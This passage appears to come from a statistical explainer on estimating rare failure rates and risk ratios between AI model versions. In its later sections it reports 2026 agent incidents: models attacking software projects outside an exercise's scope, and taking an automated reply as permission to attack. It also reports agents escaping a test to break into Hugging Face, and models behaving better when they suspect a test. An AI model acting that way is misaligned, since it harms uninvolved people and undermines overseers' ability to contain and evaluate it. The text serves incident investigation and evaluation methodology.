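However, typical errors can be much smaller than the 95% margin. Yang and colleagues published estimates for five tokens with known probabilities between 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. The ratio of any two estimates is within a factor of about 2.1 of the true ratio. For one pair, the true ratio is 124 and the estimated ratio is 188. But these ratios compare different events in one model, and judging by the reported hit rates, the estimates probably used more than 128 samples.

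### When errors cancel

So far we have treated the two errors as independent. If the method is off by the same factor on both versions, that factor cancels in the ratio. Suppose p1 is 10⁻⁵ and p0 is 10⁻⁷, so the true ratio is 100. A method that overestimates both probabilities tenfold still gives a ratio of 100. A method that overestimates only the baseline tenfold gives a ratio of 10, which lowers the estimated fraction of attributable risk from 0.99 to 0.9.

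Partial cancellation helps less than one might expect. With a margin of 1.2 orders for each estimate, the ratio's error factor depends on how strongly the two errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the errors | Error factor for the ratio |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 120 |
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 |

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is only as accurate as a single estimate. The errors have to be nearly identical for the ratio to be within a factor of three or four of its true value.

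Published results give little reason to assume this. The table shows typical errors for Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods on the letter template, calculated from their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale:

| Model | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | factor of 2.7 | factor of 4.6 |
| 2 layers | factor of 4.2 | factor of 3.2 |
| 4 layers | factor of 8.5 | factor of 2.7 |

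ITGIS becomes less accurate as the models get larger, while MHIS becomes more accurate. If someone used ITGIS to compare the one-layer and four-layer models, the two errors would differ so much in size that the ratio would typically be wrong by a factor of about three. This would be true even if the errors were always in the same direction and grew in proportion.

These models differ from each other more than a chat model differs from its fine-tuned version, so errors might cancel better in the company's case. The published scores can't show whether they do, because Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates for each model before scoring them, which removed much of the systematic error that might have cancelled. The remaining error is mostly scatter from token to token, and nobody appears to have published how closely that scatter agrees between two versions of one model.

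Accuracy also depends on the prompts. On the four-layer model, ITGIS was typically off by a factor of 4 for jumbled English and 13 for hexadecimal strings. The company will use the same input distribution for both versions, but the errors in the two estimates may still differ. For example, the fine-tuned model might fail mainly on questions about code while the old one failed mainly on questions about cleaning, so the two estimates would depend on different prompts.

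Forecasts have both systematic and random error. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would exceed a threshold, the log-normal method was wrong by 3.7 orders of magnitude on average. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets reduced this only to 3.5, so nearly all of the error was systematic. Averaging roughly halved the Gumbel-tail method's much smaller error. In principle, the log-normal method could still give the better risk ratio, because systematic errors can cancel when one estimate is divided by the other. But the two versions' errors would have to match closely. If one error were 3.5 orders of magnitude and the other 10% smaller, the ratio would still be off by a factor of 2.2.

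Errors also vary with how rare the event is, and p1 and p0 differ whenever the ratio isn't 1. QLD overestimates the rarest events most, which makes the risk ratio too small. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' estimates for a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ were widely scattered and mostly too low. A baseline with that error would make the ratio too large. The errors are therefore most likely to cancel when the two probabilities are close, which is also when the company most needs them to.

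The company can test directly whether the errors cancel. It could choose about twenty broader events that are common enough to count in both versions, such as mentions of particular ingredients, and estimate each event's risk ratio both with its chosen method and by counting. If the method's ratios are much more accurate than its separate probabilities, the errors are cancelling, at least for events of that rarity.

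It can also make the errors more alike by drawing one set of answers from a single proposal and reweighting that set twice, once for each version. Both estimates then depend on the same sampled failures, so chance affects them in a similar way. But the proposal has to cover the failures of both versions. If it misses a kind of failure that only the old model produces, the baseline will be too low and the ratio too high.

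### When the baseline count is zero

Suppose the company runs each version a million times and finds 12 recipes from the fine-tuned model and none from the old one. Dividing 12 by 0 gives an infinite ratio, but the counts still give a lower bound on the true ratio.

Because the two samples are the same size, each failure comes from the fine-tuned model with probability RR / (1 + RR). The chance that all 12 do is

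(RR / (1 + RR))¹².

A two-sided 95% interval excludes any ratio that makes this chance smaller than 2.5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.025 gives RR / (1 + RR) ≈ 0.735, so the lower bound is about 2.8 for the risk ratio and 0.64 for the fraction of attributable risk. The data put no upper limit on the ratio, so the fraction could be anything from 0.64 to 1.

| Failures in the new model, with none in an equal sample from the old | Lower bound on the risk ratio | Lower bound on the fraction |
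|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.96 |

Five failures against none don't rule out that the fine-tuning had no effect. Ten are enough to put the ratio above 2.

If the samples differ in size, the bound is multiplied by the ratio of old-model runs to new-model runs. With 12 failures in a million runs of the fine-tuned model and none in ten million runs of the old one, the lower bound rises to 28. When the baseline count is zero, extra runs of the old model raise the bound as long as none of them produces a recipe. If one does, the company has a finite estimate of the ratio instead.

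A zero estimate from a failed search gives no such bound, because the search may have missed the failures. When Yang and colleagues tested the Markov-chain method on three tokens, it evaluated 128,000 answers for each token and returned zero every time, although the true probabilities were 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. If p1 were 10⁻⁵, the risk ratio would be about 6 with the first of these probabilities as the baseline and about 700 with the last. Yang and colleagues add that such chains can pass the standard convergence checks without ever finding the event.

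Of the 128,000 answers, 6,090 were ordinary samples from the original model. By the 3/n rule, those alone give an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is far too high to be useful here. A company planning a search could include more ordinary samples. If it draws half of N answers from the old model and half from a proposal, and finds no failures, the ordinary half gives a 95% upper bound of about 6/N.

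### Estimating the ratio directly

The company doesn't need to estimate p0 and p1 separately if both versions sample their answers at random and it can calculate the probability that each gives to any answer. Let P1(y) be the probability of answer y in the fine-tuned model and P0(y) its probability in the old one. Then

p0 / p1 = the average of P0(y) / P1(y) over failures y drawn from the fine-tuned model.

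To see why, note that answer y makes up a share P1(y) / p1 of the fine-tuned model's failures. The average is therefore

Σ [P1(y) / p1] × [P0(y) / P1(y)] = Σ P0(y) / p1 = p0 / p1,

where the sums run over all failing answers. This is importance sampling with the fine-tuned model as the proposal for the old one. Subtracting the average from 1 gives the fraction of attributable risk, and inverting it gives the risk ratio.

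The formula also works when the prompts vary. Each prompt's probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The company can therefore use logged prompts without knowing their probabilities, which it would need for importance sampling over prompts.

The direct formula can require far fewer runs than counting. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the recipe once in 1,000 runs and the old one once in 100 million. Counting would take about ten billion runs of the old model to estimate p0 to within 10%. With the direct formula, 100,000 runs of the fine-tuned model produce about 100 failures, and the old model is only needed to compute the probabilities of those 100 answers. If P0(y) / P1(y) were the same for all of them, the estimate would be exact.

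In practice the values will differ. Suppose the company collects five failures:

| Failure | P0(y) / P1(y) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 16% |
| B | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| C | 0.1 | 80% |
| D | 0.004 | 3.2% |
| E | 0 | 0% |

The values sum to 0.125 and average 0.025, so the estimated risk ratio is 40 and the fraction is 0.975. Failure C supplies 80% of the total. Without it, the average would be about 0.006 and the ratio 160. The effective sample size is only about 1.5, so the company needs many more failures before it can rely on this estimate.

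The zero for failure E means the old model could not have written that answer. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every answer some probability, but many chatbots never pick tokens below a cut-off. The company has to calculate both probabilities with the temperature and cut-off the chatbot used.

### Conditions for the direct estimate

The derivation requires a representative sample of the fine-tuned model's failures. User complaints may not be representative, since people are more likely to report a dangerous recipe than a vague one. Failures found in random runs of the fine-tuned model are more likely to be representative, even if they take longer to collect.

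Like any proposal, the fine-tuned model must also be able to produce every failure that the old model can. Models that always take the top token can break this rule. In the example from the first section, the old model fails on one prompt in a million and the new model fails on four. If those four include the old failure, the average over the new failures is 1/4, which gives the correct ratio of 4. If fine-tuning fixed the old failure and created four new ones, the average is zero and the estimated ratio is infinite, although the true ratio is still 4.

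Random sampling satisfies the condition on paper, but a finite sample can still miss the old model's main way of failing. Suppose there are two kinds of recipe:

| Kind of recipe | Old model | Fine-tuned model | Old divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 |
| Story | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 |
| Both together | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁴ | about 0.1 |

The true risk ratio is about 10. But only one in 10,000 of the fine-tuned model's failures is a story, so a sample of 100 failures will almost certainly contain only lists. The estimated ratio is then 1,000, which is 100 times too high, and the values are so similar that the estimate looks precise. This error always exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning, because leaving out ways the old model fails can only lower the baseline estimate.

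Long answers cause a different difficulty because each value is again a product with one factor per token. Suppose the logarithms of these factors vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their sum is roughly normal. A 10% relative standard error then requires about 170 failures for answers of 100 tokens, 5,400 for 400 tokens and 810,000 for 900 tokens. A fine-tuning run that taught the model a new format could easily change token probabilities by more than this example assumes.

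The company can sometimes compute the product over fewer tokens. If the event is any mention of the key ingredient, the answer counts as a failure as soon as the ingredient appears, so the company can stop at that token and compare the probabilities of the text up to that point. The company can do this less often when the event is a working recipe, because the judge may need the whole answer.

Judge errors also matter here, but they are easier to correct. A wrongly flagged refusal is often about equally probable in both versions, so its value is close to 1. Adding one such refusal to the five failures above raises the average from 0.025 to about 0.19 and lowers the estimated ratio from 40 to about 5. As with a steered copy, people can check the flagged answers by hand, starting with those that have the largest values.

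### Using failures from both versions

Statisticians call this problem estimating a ratio of normalizing constants. A normalizing constant is the number you divide a set of weights by to make them add up to 1. If each failing answer is weighted by its ordinary probability under a model, the constant is p1 for the fine-tuned model and p0 for the old model. MHIS uses a related identity to estimate Z, and Wu and Hilton point out that estimating normalizing constants for distributions over text is a more general version of the rare-output problem.

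Meng and Wong's 1996 paper *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity* covers methods that draw samples from both distributions. In the notation used here, their identity is

p0 / p1 = (average of P0(y) h(y) over new-model failures) / (average of P1(y) h(y) over old-model failures),

where h is any positive function for which both averages are finite. Choosing h(y) = 1 / P1(y) makes the denominator 1 and gives the direct formula again. Choosing h(y) = 1 / (P1(y) + c·P0(y)), where c is a rough guess at the risk ratio, prevents any single answer from having an enormous value. Physicists have used a method of this kind since Charles Bennett introduced it in 1976, and the Markov-chain method for language models uses a version of it to combine its samples.

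The old model's failures are hard to obtain, but a trained copy of the old model could produce some, with importance weights to correct their frequencies. Even a few would be a useful check. In the example with lists and stories, 99% of the old model's failures are stories, so the company would see that they look nothing like the fine-tuned model's failures.

It could then run the direct formula in reverse, averaging P1(y) / P0(y) over the old model's failures to estimate the risk ratio itself. If all of those failures were stories, the reverse estimate would be 0.001, a millionth of the forward estimate of 1,000. If one in 100 were a list, the reverse estimate would be about 10, the correct value. Either result would show that the forward estimate can't be trusted. Close agreement would be encouraging, but both estimates could still miss the same kind of recipe.

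This use of the identity is a derivation, and nobody appears to have tested it as a way to attribute a language model's failures. It would be fairly easy to test on the single-token events that Yang and colleagues used. Researchers could fine-tune a small model, calculate accurate reference probabilities for thousands of tokens before and after fine-tuning, and compare the ratios of those probabilities with direct estimates from a few hundred sampled answers that contain each token.

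## Applying the methods to agents and real incidents

The toxic-gas recipe was one answer to one prompt. Many failures reported in 2026 instead involved agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. An agent may work for hours before it fails, and what it does depends on what it finds along the way. But some agent failures are so common in tests that counting them is enough to estimate their probability.

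### A ratio from counting

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders while solving a security exercise (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). Each exercise named the systems the agent was allowed to attack, and the agent learned that all earlier attempts had failed. The event studied was an unrequested attempt to insert malicious code into a software project outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the results of every command, so the agents couldn't reach any real system.

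According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. If Astra's rate is p1 and Sol's is p0, the risk ratio is about 4.6 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.78.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, which gives about 500 runs per model. Astra's rate is exactly 146 out of 500. No whole number out of 500 rounds to 6.3%, so Sol's total was probably slightly different, but it must have had about 31 failures. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is then

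√((1 − 0.292) / 146 + (1 − 0.063) / 31) ≈ 0.19,

which gives a 95% interval of 3.2 to 6.7 for the ratio and 0.69 to 0.85 for the fraction.

This interval is too narrow if runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. In the extreme case where all five runs of a scenario always agree, each model has only 100 independent observations, and the interval for the ratio widens to about 2 to 10. Someone with the run-by-run results could calculate a better interval by resampling whole scenarios and keeping both models' runs of each scenario together.

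### Two models differ in more than one way

The ratio of 4.6 describes the difference between two products. It doesn't show which difference between them matters, and there are several candidates.

Ability is one factor that could affect the results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. In the attack test, many runs stalled at an early stage until the budget ran out. A more capable model would get past that stage more often even if it were no more willing to attack.

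The models also differ in how they treat the operator. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often in early tests, it asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. Sol never asked. A human operator who answered "no" might therefore have lowered Astra's attack rate without affecting Sol's.

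The ratio can reverse when the tasks and the event change. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and found about half as many flags for serious misbehavior with Astra as with Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If each flag came from a separate task and both models did the same tasks, the risk ratio is 0.47, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.7. Both ratios can be correct, because OpenAI counted many kinds of misbehavior in ordinary work and the Institute counted one kind in scenarios designed to provoke it.

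Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes much closer to isolating a cause. In the same ten scenarios, they added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If the suspected cause is the absence of that sentence, the risk ratio is 6.4 and the fraction attributable to it is 0.84. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 2.4 to 17 if the runs are independent, and wider if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. The result applies only to scenarios in which Astra was already likely to attack.

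The same cause may have contributed to a real incident. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. The experiment with the added sentence makes that explanation more plausible. But it doesn't show what fraction of the incident's misbehavior this cause explains, because it tested only Astra, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 recorded actions.

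Comparing those 17 actions with Sol's 2 also doesn't give a risk ratio of 8.5, because a single run can contain several actions and the models may not have had equal numbers of runs.

### Replaying an incident from a saved point

Investigators can rerun an incident from partway through. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the July run just before Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a real person's project. They used a compaction summary, a condensed record of earlier work that lets an agent continue after its transcript gets too long. They edited the summary, let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated results, and checked whether it continued the attack.

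Mythos 5 continued in every observed run, even with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With that information and a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. If its rate without that section was close to 100%, the risk ratio for leaving the section out is about 8, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 39.

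Such a replay estimates only the second factor in

Pr[attack] = Pr[reaching the saved point] × Pr[attack after reaching it].

Replaying from the saved point is enough to assess a ban that appears only there, but a training change could affect both how often a run reaches that point and how often the model then attacks. Suppose the new model reaches the saved point in one run in 1,000 and then attacks 80% of the time, while the old model reaches it in one run in 20,000 and then attacks 40% of the time. The replay gives a risk ratio of 2, but the ratio for whole runs is 40.

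A model's answers about whether it considers the attack acceptable are a poor guide to its behavior. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Investigators therefore need to let the agent act, at least in a simulation, even though asking it would take even fewer resources.

### When agents influence one another

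In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal security tests. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so Astra's rate in the Institute's test doesn't describe these agents.

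It would be a mistake to treat this as 1,200 runs with 700 failures. If the agents were independent, the failure rate would be 58%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. But an agent that reads another's message may copy its plan. If the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents provide as much information about the rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 agents are worth about 10, and the margin grows to about 31 percentage points.

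Communication also changes what the risk ratio measures. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack on its own, and that once any agent starts one, 700 agents take part. The table compares this group with one whose agents can't communicate.

| | Agents can communicate | Agents are isolated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one attacker | 0.113 | 0.113 | 1 |
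| Average number of attackers | 79 | 0.12 | about 660 |

The message channel has no effect on whether an attack happens, but it accounts for nearly all the attackers. An investigator must therefore decide whether to explain why an attack happened or why so many agents attacked. The formula for independent queries also fails here. On average, 6.6% of the communicating agents attack. If each agent attacked independently with that probability, an attack would be almost certain, but the true chance is 11%.

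The whole group is therefore the natural unit to count. To estimate p1, OpenAI would have to rerun all 1,200 agents many times in a sealed copy of the test, then do the same without the suspected cause to estimate p0. The incident itself provides little evidence of how often such a group would fail, because it is only one observation and people are studying it because it went wrong.

A weighted ensemble, which makes more copies of partly finished runs that seem likely to fail, might reduce the compute needed. The program would have to copy every agent and all their shared messages and files. Nobody appears to have tried this with a group of agents.

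### Long runs

Long runs make counting expensive. In the test on the well-defended network, the median run of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, the 30,000 clean runs needed for an upper bound of one in 10,000 would cost about $5 million, and an upper bound of one in a million would cost about $500 million.

Long runs also make importance weights much more uneven. In the previous section's example, the direct estimate of the risk ratio needed about 170 failures for 100-token answers. For an agent that writes a million tokens, 170 failures are enough only if the logarithms of the token ratios have a standard deviation of at most 0.001, a hundredth of the value in that example. If the standard deviation is 0.003, the estimate needs about 810,000 failures.

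Yang and colleagues suggest that a language model trained as a proposal may make it possible to assess agents over longer tasks, but they tested the idea only on answers of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues limit the importance weights by using an altered model for only the first part of an answer. For an agent, the altered stretch could instead begin at a saved point shortly before the decision of interest. As with a replay, the estimate would then leave out the probability of reaching that point.

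### Simulating the other side of the conversation

An agent's run also contains replies from users, websites and programs. The probability of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

Pr[model's action | history] × Pr[reply | history and action].

If two versions of the model work in the same environment, the probabilities of the environment's replies cancel when a run's probability under one version is divided by its probability under the other. The direct estimate therefore needs only the probabilities of the agent's actions under both versions, and no formula for how a website responds.

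Producing new runs is harder. Once an agent takes an action it didn't take in the recorded run, the log contains no reply to that action. The Institute used a language model to write plausible replies, so its rates depend partly on how well that model imitates real systems.

The simulator can also interfere with the sampling. Souly and colleagues instructed it to replace a reply when the tested model detected a mistake, and the simulator could also return to an earlier point and try something else. This made the exercises more realistic, but the finished runs were no longer samples from one fixed process. If the simulator made more corrections for Astra than for Sol, their tests also differed somewhat.

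### When the model suspects a test

In Järviniemi and colleagues' version of the attack test, Astra's reasoning described its results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol. A model might attack more readily if it treats the victims as imaginary, so the researchers left Astra out of their replays of the July incident.

We can't tell from the overall rates how much this matters. In that version of the test, Astra completed attacks in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. Only 11% of Astra's runs contained no claim of fabrication. For runs without such claims, the published totals allow any attack rate from 0 to 100% for Astra and from 0 to about 9% for Sol, so the risk ratio could take any value. A table of attacks with and without claims of fabrication would narrow this down, although a model can suspect a simulation without writing that it does, or claim fabrication only to justify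 an attack.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look safer. Mythos 5 completed attacks in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, a ratio of 200. But the newer Anthropic models suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to better alignment. If a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, its measured p0 will be lower than its p0 in real use.

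Tasks taken from real logs and better simulations should help. But the logs must include ordinary runs as well as failures, or the estimated rates will be too high.

### From one network pass to many

The activation methods covered earlier estimate the probability of one token from one pass through a network. An agent makes a new pass for every token, and several agents may exchange text. When the Alignment Research Center published its 2024 proposal for estimating tail risk, a reader questioned whether these estimates could extend to such systems.

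The reader's main concern was chains of reasoning. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs a million layer steps, and after each pass the program makes an abrupt choice of one token, which the reader argued is hard to handle mathematically. Within one pass, we may be able to identify activations that a safe network should never produce. But in a useful chain of reasoning, the model has to consider warning signs and still reach the right conclusion, so the presence of a warning sign proves little.

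One of the researchers replied that the gap between analyzing a single pass and analyzing a chain of reasoning is real but probably not that large. A method that works for a single pass would already have to account for the abstract concepts the network uses, and following a chain of reasoning should require much the same. The researcher noted that in systems made of several models, some of the relevant facts are in the text the models exchange and others are inside the networks. Even facts spread across the system can affect its output only through what some model does with them.

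The researcher also distinguished worst-case estimates, which should extend easily to larger systems, from estimates for typical inputs, which probably would not but could still be useful. Estimating p1 and p0 requires typical inputs.

Neither side offered experiments, and the later tests don't settle the disagreement because they cover only single tokens in models with at most four layers. The Hugging Face messages illustrate both positions. Investigators can read the agents' messages to each other and could estimate how often a given message leads its reader to join an attack. But multiplying such rates across 1,200 agents would rely again on the failed assumption that their decisions are independent.

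### Records and access

Even an investigator who had solved these problems would need the developer's cooperation. The Institute could read the models' full reasoning and switch off the safeguards that block cyberattacks, which outsiders ordinarily can't do. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the models too strongly for finishing tasks, but they lacked the training information to test this. If the developer has deleted the model version that preceded a suspected training change, retraining may not reproduce it exactly. Estimating the change's effect without retraining would still require training records.

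Disclosure can be private. For the July incident, the Institute and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers at each organization read the complete transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones. They also shared the transcripts with METR. A developer could similarly keep its model weights private and calculate the probabilities of selected runs for an investigator.

To make it possible to estimate either probability after an incident, a developer would have to preserve the following and disclose it to investigators:

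- The model that failed, with its instructions, tools, safeguards and sampling settings. These are needed to estimate p1.
- The last version before each suspected change, with the same details. These are needed to estimate p0.
- The data, settings and intermediate versions from training, in case a suspected change was not saved as a separate version.
- Complete transcripts of the failed runs, including reasoning, compaction summaries, command results and any messages between agents.
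- A copy of the environment at several points in the run, or enough information to simulate it.
- The number of comparable runs for each model, including those without failures, and a record of which agents could communicate.
- A random sample of prompts or tasks from the same period, drawn without regard to how they turned out.
- The probability that each version gives to every token the model wrote in the failed runs, or a service that calculates these probabilities.
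- The judge's exact instructions, with human checks of both flagged and unflagged runs from each version.
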